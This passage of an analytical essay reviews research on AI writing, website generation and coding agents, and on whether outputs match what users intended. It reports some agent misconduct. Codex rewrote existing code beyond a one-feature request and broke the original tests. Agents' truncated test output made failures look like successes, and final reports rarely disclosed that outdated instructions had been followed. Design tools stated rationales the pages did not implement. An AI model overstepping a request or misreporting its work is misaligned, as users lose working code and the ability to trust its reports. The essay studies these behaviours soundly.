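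*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of verbalized sampling in which a program picks one of the candidate answers at random, according to their stated probabilities. That would spread users across different stories, but it would not make any user more likely to get the story they want. Showing the writer all the candidates could make that more likely, because people sometimes recognise what they want only when they see it. The candidates would still have to differ. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could see up to five ideas produced stories nearly as similar as those of writers who could see only one. However, the writers allowed five ideas requested only 2.55 on average, and GPT-4 was not instructed to make each idea different.

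### What similarity says about one person's intent

Suppose two groups of ten writers each write a story, and we count how many of the 45 possible pairs in each group end the same way. In the first group, everyone wants a bedtime story with a calm ending. Working alone, five writers manage it, and the other five get stuck and finish in five different ways. With AI, all ten stories end with the hero safe in bed. In the second group, everyone is writing a sea adventure, each with a different ending in mind. The AI gives each writer an ending that someone else in the group wanted.

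| | Pairs with the same ending | Writers who got the ending they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories, alone | 10 of 45 | 5 of 10 |
| Bedtime stories, with AI | 45 of 45 | 10 of 10 |
| Sea stories, alone | 0 of 45 | 10 of 10 |
| Sea stories, with AI | 0 of 45 | 0 of 10 |

The bedtime stories converge because the AI helps everyone reach the same goal. For the sea stories, the AI shuffles the endings among the writers. The set of ten endings doesn't change, so no score calculated from the endings alone can detect the failure, however good the embedding.

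Researchers can learn more about individuals from the similarity of their stories if they also know what each person wanted to write. If ten writers wanted ten different endings and their finished stories have only three, at most three writers got the ending they wanted. Doshi and Hauser told people to write anything they liked and did not record what they had in mind, so this calculation is not possible for their experiment. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the groups presumably started with much the same range of wishes. The narrower range of stories then means that some people wrote a different story from the one they would have written alone, though they may have liked it better.

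Some users intend their work to differ from other people's. A college applicant's personal statement won't be memorable if hundreds of others tell the same story, even if it fits the applicant's life well. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied statements by 372,793 applicants in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* to test whether AI makes wording more varied but ideas more alike. Applicants would have trouble noticing that pattern because their own statements would look fresh to them. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the group's work becomes less varied.

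### Who chooses the idea

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) studied how similar students' stories were and what the writers wanted. Each of the 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. In the first, the AI did everything and students could only approve or reject the results. In the second, students came up with the idea and outline, and the AI wrote and edited the story. In the third, students worked with the AI throughout.

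On the first day, the stories' average similarity to the rest of their group was 64.7 out of 100. With AI, it rose to 71.0 where students planned the story, 74.3 where they shared the work with the AI, and 77.9 where the AI led. The students also rated whether the process had been flexible enough "to achieve what you wanted". This rating fell clearly only where the AI led, from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7. In the other two groups, the stories became more alike without a comparable fall in the rating.

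The question is about the process, and a student could have had plenty of flexibility and still written a disappointing story. The difference between the groups in how much the rating changed was also not statistically significant. When the AI led, the researchers had told students not to contribute ideas, so the design itself caused some frustration. Still, the rating is closer to evidence about intent than a similarity score is.

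In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested at which stages a person's work still influences the finished story. They passed stories through planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, usually with GPT-4 Turbo doing every step but one. Variety, defined as one minus the average similarity between pairs of stories, was 0.19 when the AI did everything and 0.53 when people did. It was 0.36 when a person wrote the plan but only 0.21 when people wrote the reviews, because the AI mostly didn't follow their advice. Among the mixed chains, variety was highest (0.40) when people made the revisions, which no AI then rewrote.

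Reviewers' and planners' ratings of their own creative contribution did not differ detectably, even though reviewers' comments had little effect on how varied the stories were. A tool that asks users to comment on an AI's draft may give them a sense of control without much influence over the story.

### Writers with the most to gain

Some of the variety in unassisted writing comes from people failing to do what they set out to do. In one of the all-human chains in the study by Li and colleagues, the prompt called for a story about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next writer turned the scene into an AI waking up in a body. This made the story less of an outlier, and readers' ratings rose from 4 to 5.75 out of 7 for fit with the prompt and from 3.75 to 5.75 for creativity. Beginners working without AI can also depart from their own intent,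 as when they want to write something exciting but produce something dull.

Doshi and Hauser's results fit this argument. Before writing, each person listed ten words as different from each other as possible, a common test of creativity. Access to five AI ideas made no detectable difference to the ratings of high scorers' stories. For low scorers, it raised novelty by 10.7% and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6%, which put them level with the high scorers.

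But these ratings came from readers, who did not know what the writers had been trying to do. The writers did not rate their own stories more highly when they had access to AI. Hosanagar and Ahn also report that weaker writers improved most, but part of that is probably regression to the mean. Students who happened to write unusually badly on the first day would tend to do better on the second even without AI. Doshi and Hauser avoided this problem by using a separate test to sort the writers.

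A beginner may also want a story that is both good and their own, and AI can produce a good story that isn't theirs. Of the three arrangements that Hosanagar and Ahn tried, the one in which students planned the story and the AI wrote it looks like the best for someone with a clear idea and weak prose. It produced the most varied stories, and their quality was not detectably lower than that of the students' unassisted work. One student said that shaping the story from the start kept it "aligned with my vision". But the AI's drafts could lose the writer's personal style, and one student said of the writing that "it just didn't have my voice".

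## Websites generated from a short description

The students who planned their own stories got more varied results than those who let ChatGPT lead. Someone who asks for a website in one sentence usually leaves both the planning and the building to the AI, and may lack the skills to check either. Programmers call it *vibe coding* when someone describes the result they want in everyday language and lets a model write the code.

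### From prompt to published page

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, divide the process into six stages, numbered from zero. They reviewed 13 academic papers and 50 less formal sources, such as blog posts and forum threads, and the lead author spent a week building sites with six popular tools. Their work gives a good picture of how the process runs but not of how often it goes wrong. For the bakery, it would look like this:

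| Stage | What the owner does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Choice of tool | Picks a chatbot or a specialised site builder | Brings its own model and usual technology |
| 1. Prompt | Describes the page | Nothing yet |
| 2. Generation | Waits | Settles layout, colours, content and technology |
| 3. Preview | Compares the page with what they had in mind | Displays the page, often with a description |
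| 4. Revision | Asks for changes | Rewrites the code |
| 5. Publication | Decides whether to put the page online | Handles most of the technical work |

The AI makes nearly all the default choices at stage 2, without the owner's involvement. The owner can see the layout and colours a moment later, but not the technology, which is usually plain web code or React, a popular library for building interfaces. Revision is the main chance to restore what the owner wanted, but the owner can only ask for changes to things they notice. An owner who dislikes the font can ask for a friendlier one, but may never find out that the order form accepts orders for days when the shop is closed.

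Four of the six tools displayed a plan before building, and only Replit asked for more detail when the prompt was too short. ChatGPT and v0, a site builder from Vercel, went straight to the finished page. The tools have probably changed since, but Shin and colleagues point out that displaying a plan is not enough, because the user has little opportunity to respond before the code appears.

One example from Shin and colleagues is a website for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese cultural preference, although earlier research that the paper cites found that Japanese web design favors dense, information-rich pages. A particular chain might still prefer the minimalist version, especially one known for its plainness, such as Muji, but the models had no information about this chain's taste. They presented a default as a fact about the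 client's culture, and a user who did not know Japanese web design would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Checking the stated reasons against the page

Many tools now explain their designs in this way. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations match what the tools build. They gave each of five tools the same 24 tasks, which produced 120 interfaces. Eight tasks were mainly about structure (how to organise the information), eight about styling, and eight about function, such as a reservation system in which people choose a date, enter their details and confirm. The tools had to use plain web code without outside libraries.

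The first metric, the Thinking Fidelity Score, measures how much of its own stated reasoning a tool carries out. The researchers extracted every claim concrete enough to check, such as "I will use a three-column grid", and ignored vague ones about being user-friendly. Two people then compared each claim with the page and rated it as fully, partially or not implemented. The score is

TFS = (fully implemented + ½ × partially implemented) / all claims

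The average score was 0.75 overall and 0.66 for functional tasks. The paper's abstract reports that roughly 25% of design reasons were not implemented, and 34% for functional requirements. Those percentages come from subtracting the scores from 1, which counts a half-built feature as half missing. Ten claims would score 0.75 if seven were complete, one was half-built and two were missing, or if five were complete and five were half-built. So at most 25% of the claims were missing altogether, and between 25% and 50% were not fully built.

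The second metric, the Principle Adherence Score, comes closer to measuring intent because it covers needs that the prompt only implies. For each task, the researchers chose two established design principles and wrote a prompt in which the users' situation called for both but neither was named. A page's score is the fraction of the two principles that evaluators judged it to implement. The average was 0.54 across all tools and tasks. The table converts these scores into counts and lists the model behind each tool.

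| Tool and model | Claims carried out, all tasks | Claims carried out, functional tasks | Implied needs met, all tasks | Implied needs met, functional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 26 of 48 | 1 of 16 |
| Bolt (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 29 of 48 | 1 of 16 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35 of 48 | 6 of 16 |
| v0 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 27 of 48 | 1 of 16 |
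| Firebase Studio (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 14 of 48 | 0 of 16 |

Without Firebase Studio, which lowers the averages, the fidelity score would be about 0.81 overall and 0.72 for functional tasks. The failure to meet implied needs was much more general. The five tools together met 122 of 160 of these needs in structure and styling but only 9 of 80 in function. The functional principles included letting people know what the system is doing, letting them undo an action, and helping them recover from mistakes. A bakery order form would fail the first of these if nothing on the screen changed when a customer pressed "Order".

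Claude's results show why both metrics are necessary. It scored 0.85 for carrying out its functional claims but met only one of the sixteen implied needs. Because the tool chose which claims to make, its explanation can accurately describe a page that does not do what the person needs.

The functional result may be somewhat too harsh. Evaluators could not give partial credit, and Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that working without libraries makes interactive features harder to build. Each tool also had only one attempt per task, using models from 2025, and current models may well do better. The needs came from general design principles rather than a particular person's wishes, so a page could meet them and still disappoint its owner.

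The third metric, the Design Homogeneity Index, measures how similar the pages made by different tools are. The researchers took a screenshot of every page and compared all ten pairs of tools on each task in three ways. They compared overall appearance using UIClip, a model that represents interface designs as embeddings. They compared colour by calculating how far one page's mix of colours would have to shift to match the other's, and layout by detecting the elements on each page with software and counting the edits needed to turn one arrangement into the other.

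The average distance between two tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 for appearance, from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, and from 20.6 to 39.7 for colour. The narrow ranges for appearance and layout mean only that every pair of tools differed by a similar amount, which could be large, so they do not establish the convergence that Imteyaz and colleagues infer. They acknowledge that they had no pages by human designers to compare with, and without such pages it is hard to call any of these distances small.

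The figures suggest that the similarity comes from tools running on the same company's models. Claude and v0 were the closest pair in both appearance and colour, and Claude and Bolt were the closest in layout. All three ran on Anthropic's models. A bakery owner who tries a second tool to get a different look may end up using the same model again.

### Why a persuasive explanation hides a departure

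Reading a statement that customers can correct their orders takes a few seconds, but testing it by placing and changing an order takes several minutes. An owner in a hurry therefore has a reason to accept the statement without testing it. Functional faults are also the hardest to spot in a preview. Anyone can see that a heading is the wrong colour, but no one will notice that an error message is missing until someone makes an error.

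Professional vocabulary can also make a default look like a decision. An owner puzzled by a sparse page might ask for more products on it, but may instead conclude that the designer knew best if the tool has explained that generous white space "establishes a clear visual hierarchy". In the Japanese example, the explanation even appealed to the client's own culture.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the study did not test them, since no users read the explanations. Imteyaz and colleagues rely on other research, which found that the way a system presented its reasons changed how much people trusted the same decision. Explanations can also help users by pointing out guesses that only the owner can check, such as "I assumed that you don't take orders online". Most design rationales list the merits of the design instead of the information the tool lacked.

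### Holding on to the first design

Even an owner who sees the faults may stay close to the first version. *Design fixation*, an unconscious attachment to a limited set of ideas, is the visual counterpart of the anchoring that writers experience with autocomplete. *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which AI image generators increased fixation compared with traditional sources of inspiration, and people came up with fewer and less varied ideas. The finding may not apply to generated websites, because those image generators are now years old and a picture for inspiration differs from a working page that someone could publish.

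A more recent study of interfaces gives a less uniform picture. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (Bhat, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 14 people redesigned Apple's or Google's health app. They first rated what mattered to them and put ideas on sticky notes, then used Figma Make, which generates working interfaces from prompts. They felt in control of the design (4.29 out of 5) and mostly did not find the results generic (2.36).

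The designs partly support them. Participants who wanted better charts got very different ones, and two who redesigned the tracking of menstrual cycles ended up with different displays. But the chatbots that three participants added all had message bubbles, suggested questions and a text box. These participants may have wanted that design, because people know how a chat window works. The study had no comparison group and few chatbots, so it can't show whether the similarity came from the model's habits or from a convention that users share.

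Planning first had mixed effects. One participant said the notes "kind of kept me on track", while another described the researchers' categories as a "bubble" that encouraged deeper thinking inside it but not exploration outside. The effort of prompting narrowed the designs further. One person had ideas for badges, explanations of the data and an adaptive workout plan, but asked only for a workout tracker. Another stopped at one chart because prompting again would have taken more time. So people can lose some of what they wanted before the model makes any choices.

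The model's guesses helped some participants. One said that they sometimes "couldn't have verbalized what I meant" but the tool got it right. They said this after seeing the result, and may have been adapting to what they saw. But people who can't describe a design in words need a tool that guesses.

### Telling the model to avoid its habits

Anthropic's *Frontend Design* add-on is meant to improve the guess itself. It is a *skill*, a file of instructions that Claude reads when a task calls for them. Anthropic lists more than 1.1 million installs. An early version told Claude to avoid purple gradients and overused fonts such as Inter, Roboto and Arial, to choose an extreme tone such as "brutally minimal" or "maximalist chaos", and to make every design different.

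The company's later advice suggests that one default style replaced another. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), published on Anthropic's site in October, gives a similar list of things to avoid and suggests replacement fonts, including Playfair Display and Fraunces for an editorial look. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* then describes that model's "consistent default house style" as cream backgrounds, a terracotta or amber accent, and serif fonts such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair. The overlap does not prove that the advice caused the new style, since many human designers like these fonts too.

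The same guide warns that general instructions, such as "don't use cream", tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. Anthropic gives no figures, but it has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of its own product, so the warning is fairly good evidence that banning one default can lead the model to adopt another.

The list of banned looks has also grown. An earlier version of Anthropic's skill listed the cream page, a near-black page with one bright accent, and a page laid out like a newspaper. The newest version adds identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows, and small habits such as a label in capitals above every heading. It also notes that the terracotta is often close to the accent colour in Anthropic's own products. The list may have grown because each ban pushed the model towards its next habit, or because developers noticed more patterns.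 Newer models may behave differently. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the summaries of the guides for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 do not mention design defaults, but the page still offers the 2025 list of things to avoid.

Avoiding a familiar look is a different aim from matching what the owner wants. The newest skill does protect stated intent, with the rule that "the brief's own words always win", even when the brief asks for one of the banned looks. When the brief leaves something open, the skill adds its own preference through an instruction to imagine a client who has already rejected templated proposals and is paying for a distinctive point of view. Our baker hasn't rejected any proposals, and according to the guide for Opus 4.8, the cream-and-serif style suits hospitality, so the skill may steer the model away from the page this owner would have liked best.

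Without information about the owner, a model's best guess is the most popular look, and variety can only lower the chance of a match. Suppose there are eight possible looks for a bakery's page, and 40% of owners want the cream one, 20% a bright one, 10% each of two others, and 5% each of the remaining four. A model that always produces the cream page satisfies 40% of owners. If a ban on cream makes it always produce the bright page instead, it satisfies 20%, and the pages are just as uniform as before. If it picks a look at random each time, the pages vary, but only 12.5% of owners get what they want.

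The calculation leaves out owners who care most about looking different from their competitors. A ban may help them until those competitors install the same skill. The calculation also assumes that the default is the most popular look, which is often false. The guide calls the cream style a poor fit for healthcare, financial technology and business dashboards, so a ban that removes it there is probably an improvement.

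The skill also tells the model to use sources that could bring in real information: the subject's own materials and vocabulary, and anything the model remembers about the client's preferences. The version that named three looks told the model to pick a subject, audience and purpose if the brief did not, and to state its choice. It also told the model to do much of the planning in its private reasoning and to show ideas only when confident that the client would like them. The newest version drops that instruction and tells the model to confirm the subject with the client, which involves the client earlier, but only in deciding what the page is about.

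Tessl, a website that rates such skills, gives Anthropic's skill a score of 97%, which is 1.27 times the score without it. The score is an average over three test scenarios and does not measure whether users got the page they wanted. To measure that, researchers would need a record of what users liked before they saw any result.

### Asking questions and showing alternatives

Anthropic's guide recommends two methods that do use information from the person. The first is a concrete specification. The guide's example, for a supplement brand, gives five exact colours, the corner roundness, the type style and the section order. According to the guide, the model follows such instructions precisely. However, few bakers could write them.

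The second method is to have the model propose four visual directions, let the user pick one, and build only that. In the calculation above, four looks chosen at random have a 50% chance of including the one the owner wants, and the four most popular looks have an 80% chance. The guide's prompt describes each direction by colour codes, a typeface and a one-line reason, but most people can't picture a page from a code like #F4F1EA. Small sketches or sample pages would suit a baker better.

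Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* describes how the tool creates options for the user to choose from or combine, and recommends bringing in an existing logo and other materials. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, a commentary on the tool's instructions, quotes an instruction to offer three or more variations, starting basic and becoming more creative. If the plainest option always comes first, its position may influence the user's choice, as first suggestions do elsewhere.

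Shin and colleagues argue for more of this deliberate friction, pauses that make people reflect before they accept a default. For a café in São Paulo, a tool could show mood boards with different local styles before it writes any code. For a company, it could compare a draft with the existing brand and point out where the draft defaults to standard web styles. They also suggest placing a menu of distinctive styles, such as "Traditional Korean Ink", beside the button that generates the page. The first two proposals would help reveal what the client wants, but the menu is meant to make the web more diverse and could tempt an owner into a style unrelated to the shop.

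They did not test these ideas on users. The most relevant measurements come from Choi and colleagues, who studied images rather than websites. Their system has a model play many invented people with life stories and tastes, interviews each one about the design, and generates an image for each. The images were more varied than those from a generic assistant, but less varied than images based on the answers of comparable groups of real people. Choi and colleagues note that they did not show that each image matches its persona, so the greater variety is not evidence that the system follows a person's intent.

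They also found that open-ended questions about a bedroom, such as what someone's most important preferences are, led to more varied images than a list of questions about walls, bed, furniture, lighting and windows. This was true for both real and simulated people. A tool that starts with a fixed questionnaire may therefore introduce its own defaults, much as the sticky notes kept one participant inside a "bubble". For the bakery, asking "What should customers remember about your shop?" may reveal more than offering a choice of colour schemes.

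Questions also take time, and people who turned to AI to avoid design work may click through them. Requiring written reasons made students more selective but slowed them down, and when a page has 20 open choices, pausing at every one isn't worth the delay. It makes sense to ask about the general look and facts only the owner knows, and to use defaults that are easy to change for the rest.

### Websites were already becoming more alike

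Web design had started to converge long before language models could build a page. A 2021 study by Goree and colleagues, summarised by Imteyaz and colleagues, found that websites became more similar after 2007, with the distance between layouts falling by more than 30%. This was largely because developers adopted shared libraries and frameworks such as Bootstrap, which supply ready-made buttons, menus and grids. Treating earlier websites as handmade originals would therefore overstate how much AI has made web design more uniform.

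Shin and colleagues accept this history but see two differences. The first is that a team that adopts a framework knows it has done so, but someone who types a prompt may think anything is possible and not realise the model has fallen back on common patterns. The second is that human designers used to make small changes to the standard components. These are reasonable arguments, though neither paper measures whether AI has sped up the convergence.

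Similarity to other websites can also serve what the owner wants. Customers have learned from other sites to look for opening hours at the top or bottom of the page, so a bakery that puts them elsewhere may lose a sale. Most owners would presumably rather have hours that are easy to find than an original layout. Similarity is less useful for colours, photographs and wording, because these tell customers which shop they have found.

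On this view, the tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested often left out the conventions that help visitors most. Clear error messages, a way to undo an action and a confirmation after an order are among the oldest rules of interface design, and hardly any owner would want a page without them. But the owner has no reason to mention them in a prompt and, even after seeing a preview, won't notice they are missing until a customer calls to ask whether an order went through.

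## Coding agents choosing between habit, existing code and instructions

When someone asks an AI for their first website, the AI has no earlier work of theirs to match. Later requests are usually for additions, so the AI can read the existing code. A *coding agent* opens a project's files, edits them and runs the program to check its work. When a request leaves a choice open, the agent can use its default, copy the existing code, or follow an earlier written instruction. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran 5,625 trials to find out what agents do when these conflict.

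### A number or a piece of text

Most of the trials used a small program that keeps track of projects and their tasks. Other software, such as a phone app, gets data from the program through *endpoints*, addresses that each handle one kind of request. The program had three endpoints for tasks and three for projects, and the agent had to add one that returns a single task. The new endpoint's reply includes the task's identifier, which can be a number (1) or text ("1"). The researchers' tests accepted both, but software written for one may fail on the other. The difference can also matter to a user. A bakery that numbers its orders 0042, 0043 and so on would lose the leading zeros if the identifiers were stored as numbers instead of text.

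Zhu and colleagues studied six such choices, each between two ways of writing code that pass the same tests. The last column below, which is not from their study, covers a factor that affects who could discover a wrong choice.

| Choice | Default of all four agents | Alternative | Can other software notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number: 1 | Text: "1" | Yes |
| Field names | project_id | projectId | Yes |
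| Form of the reply | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper | Yes |
| Name of a yes/no field | completed | is_completed | Only if the reply includes it |
| Handling a missing task | Build the error reply on the spot | Pass the error to shared code | Usually not |
| Finding a priority's label | Look it up in a table | Go through a chain of conditions | No |

To separate the influences, the researchers kept the task and the tests the same and changed only the existing code and the guidance the agent received. They first deleted all six endpoints to see what the agent did by default, with nothing to copy. Next they restored the endpoints and rewrote some or all of them to use the other option. Finally, they made all six endpoints use one option and tried to steer the agent to the other with a written rule, a code example, or both. They ran each combination 15 times. The agents were Claude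 Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

### Nearby code outweighs habit

When they had nothing to copy, the four agents shared six defaults and followed them in 359 of 360 trials. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to do the job. For instance, the program stores identifiers as numbers, so returning them as text takes an extra step that the task doesn't require.

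When all six existing endpoints used the other option, the agents abandoned their default in 359 of 360 trials, partly because the task description at this stage told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. However, in trials in four open-source projects without any guidance about the choice, the agents still copied the nearby code's way of handling errors in all 945 working results that the researchers could classify.

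Habit was stronger when the agents chose whether to wrap a reply. In the open-source projects, when the nearby endpoints wrapped their replies, the agents did the same in 148 of 210 trials. Sonnet 4.6 never wrapped the reply in 30 trials on one of the projects.

Agents followed code for the same kind of data far more often than similar code elsewhere. When one of the three task endpoints used the alternative, the agents adopted it in 21% of trials, rising to 49% with two and 96% with all three. When all three project endpoints used it and the task endpoints did not, the agents adopted it in only 4%. The project files were in view in all 45 of Sonnet's identifier trials where at least one of those files used text, and Sonnet discussed the conflict in 22 of these trials, so the agents had not simply overlooked the files. The files' subject and location changed together, so the study cannot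 separate their effects.

Which file held the example could matter more than how many files did. In the test of field names, Sonnet adopted the alternative in 11 of 15 trials when only the endpoint that lists tasks used it, but in none when the other two task endpoints did. This is possibly because the new endpoint, like the one that lists tasks, only returns data, while the other two create or change it. A user who tries to predict what the agent will copy by counting examples could therefore guess wrong.

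### Stating a rule or showing an example

For the last stage, the researchers counted a success only if the code passed the tests and used the option they had specified. They tested two agents on two of the choices, with every existing endpoint using the opposite option:

| Agent and choice | No guidance | Code example | Written rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, identifier | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
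| GPT-6 Sol, identifier | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Total | 0 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

All the failures with a code example came from Sonnet, so the advantage of a rule over an example may depend heavily on the model. The rule also named the option and stated that it took precedence over the existing code, while the example did neither, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rule without that statement would have done as well.

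Agents followed the rule equally well whether it was in the task description or in an *instruction file*, a text file in the project that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and Codex reads AGENTS.md. In the four open-source projects, where all the nearby code returned unwrapped replies, a rule in this file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

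### What a passing test leaves open

A test can confirm that the program returns the right task, but it can't reveal whether the user wanted a number or text if it accepts both. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the code matches the user's wish change after a pass as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | match) / P(pass | mismatch)

If both versions always pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An owner who thought there was a 70% chance that the agent had chosen correctly should still put it at 70% after a thousand successful tests.

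*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) examined whether agents' changes to real projects passed the tests and whether they followed each project's own design rules, including rules about security checks. The association between the two was never above 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

A more specific test can help, but only once someone has written down what they want. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds such tests for requirements a code reviewer might set. Each task includes one repair that passes the ordinary tests but breaks the reviewer's requirement, and another that satisfies both. The added test distinguishes the two repairs.

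### When the existing code is the right guide

If the user has said nothing about a choice, the best guess is usually that they want new code to match the code nearby. The phone app that already reads task identifiers as numbers will probably need a number from the new endpoint too. The program is also easier to maintain if similar parts work in similar ways. The agents' preference for copying code that handles the same kind of data seems sensible for the same reasons.

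This argument is weaker if nobody chose the existing pattern. Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to build an ordering system, and the agent stores order numbers as numbers by default. In the next session, the agent copies that pattern, and after a few months the whole program follows a choice the owner never made. Zhu and colleagues did not test such a sequence, but their first two stages suggest it would happen. Code written by an AI is therefore weaker evidence of intent than code a person wrote or deliberately approved, unless other software depends on it.

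Copying existing code is also wrong when a team is moving away from the old pattern. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries, taken from open-source instruction files. The code already broke at least 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so these rules seem to describe the code the team wanted rather than the code it had.

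One such rule bars agents from using a library called MUI because "we are actively removing it". The project used MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the time of the study. An agent that followed the majority of the code would have added more uses of it. Another project's rule forbade a library that appeared in 107 places, and that number had not changed since the rule was written. That team may have postponed removing the library or given up on it, and it's impossible to tell which from the rule alone.

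### Instruction files that disagree with the code

These files are common. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) found at least one in 220 of 452 projects, with a median of 48 days since the last update. Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 98% of the folders and files these files mention exist. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) flagged outdated references to code in 23% of 356 projects, though only about two-thirds of the flagged references in a checked sample were real errors.

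Even a few wrong lines in an instruction file can matter because agents usually follow them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects where the instruction file called for one convention and the code consistently used another. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. The files contained no statement that they took precedence over the code, which suggests that the rule in the study by Zhu and colleagues would have worked without such a statement.

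Zhu and colleagues count following the file as success, while Xu and Wu count it as failure because they assumed that the file was out of date. The agent seems to have had no sign of this in their projects, and the same files and code could have belonged to a team that had just decided to change its conventions. The agents can fairly be blamed only for how they handled the disagreement. Claude Code mentioned it in 79 of 80 final replies, which gave the user a chance to correct the choice. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, which goes beyond a request for one new feature even if the file is right. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

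Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file that told agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. Following the code would be the wrong choice for the team removing MUI, but reporting inconsistencies is useful whichever source is out of date. With the added sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run.

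The harm a wrong instruction does also depends on what it replaces. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), a wrong written standard was worse than none for choices where one option was objectively better, such as storing money in whole cents. Agents chose the better option every time when the standard called for it, 33% of the time without a standard, and never when the standard called for the worse option, even though the code showed the better one.

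Some outdated instructions do damage that is easier to miss. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real ones over 732 runs. One was a command for running tests from a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, and the way they shortened the command's output often made the failure look like success. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of the bug fix ran no tests. The agents nearly always noticed and repaired the bug anyway, usually after a few extra steps. But of the 133 final reports from runs where agents had acted on an outdated instruction, only 21 mentioned it, and no agent corrected an instruction file.

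Studies that score only whether the code works find little benefit from instruction files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no significant change in success but higher costs. These results are compatible with the 117 successes out of 120, because a test that accepts both options doesn't measure whether the agent chose the one the user wanted. The results suggest using the file for preferences that an agent can't work out from the code and leaving out general descriptions of the project.

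### Instructions the user seldom sees

The company that makes a coding agent also gives it instructions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first message that 1,886 releases of five agents sent to their models. Besides the user's request, each message contained rules for behaviour, facts about the computer, and descriptions of the tools the model could use. In the latest releases, the user's words made up less than 0.1% of the message.

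That figure is so low partly because the researchers' test request was only 21 characters long. But the latest Claude Code message was about 74,000 characters, so even a 3,000-character request (roughly 500 words) would be only about 4% of the total. Length is also a poor measure of influence, since a single written rule changed the agents' choices in the other experiments.

Some of the hidden rules settle matters that users care about. Programmers write comments to explain their code, and someone learning to program may want plenty of them. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases examined, Anthropic told the model in capital letters not to add any unless asked. Anthropic changed its policy on comments five times, and in more recent releases it tells the model to match the amount in the surrounding code. In nearly all the releases, it also told the model to credit Claude as a co-author when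 recording a change.

A user who gets code without comments can't tell whether this was the model's own habit or the vendor's decision, and a software update can change the behavior even if the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model together with its surrounding software, so the defaults they measured, including the agents' respect for existing code, may come partly from the vendor's rules.

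The reasons for these rules are often missing too. Paixão and colleagues traced revisions of the four open-source agents' instructions to 496 sets of source code changes, and only 48% came with a direct explanation of why the instructions had changed. The study did not test how the rules affect the agents' work, but it does show that a user who wants comments, or doesn't want Claude credited, should say so explicitly.

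### Asking before the code exists

A written rule helps only with choices that someone foresaw. An agent can ask the user about the rest. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking could help on 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, completing 67%.

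The difference between 49% and 75% is a good argument for written specifications, at least when the client knows what to put in them. *The Specification Gap* (2026) similarly found that adding detail to an incomplete specification helped agents that build parts of a program separately to make those parts fit together. Analysing the conflicts afterwards did not help.

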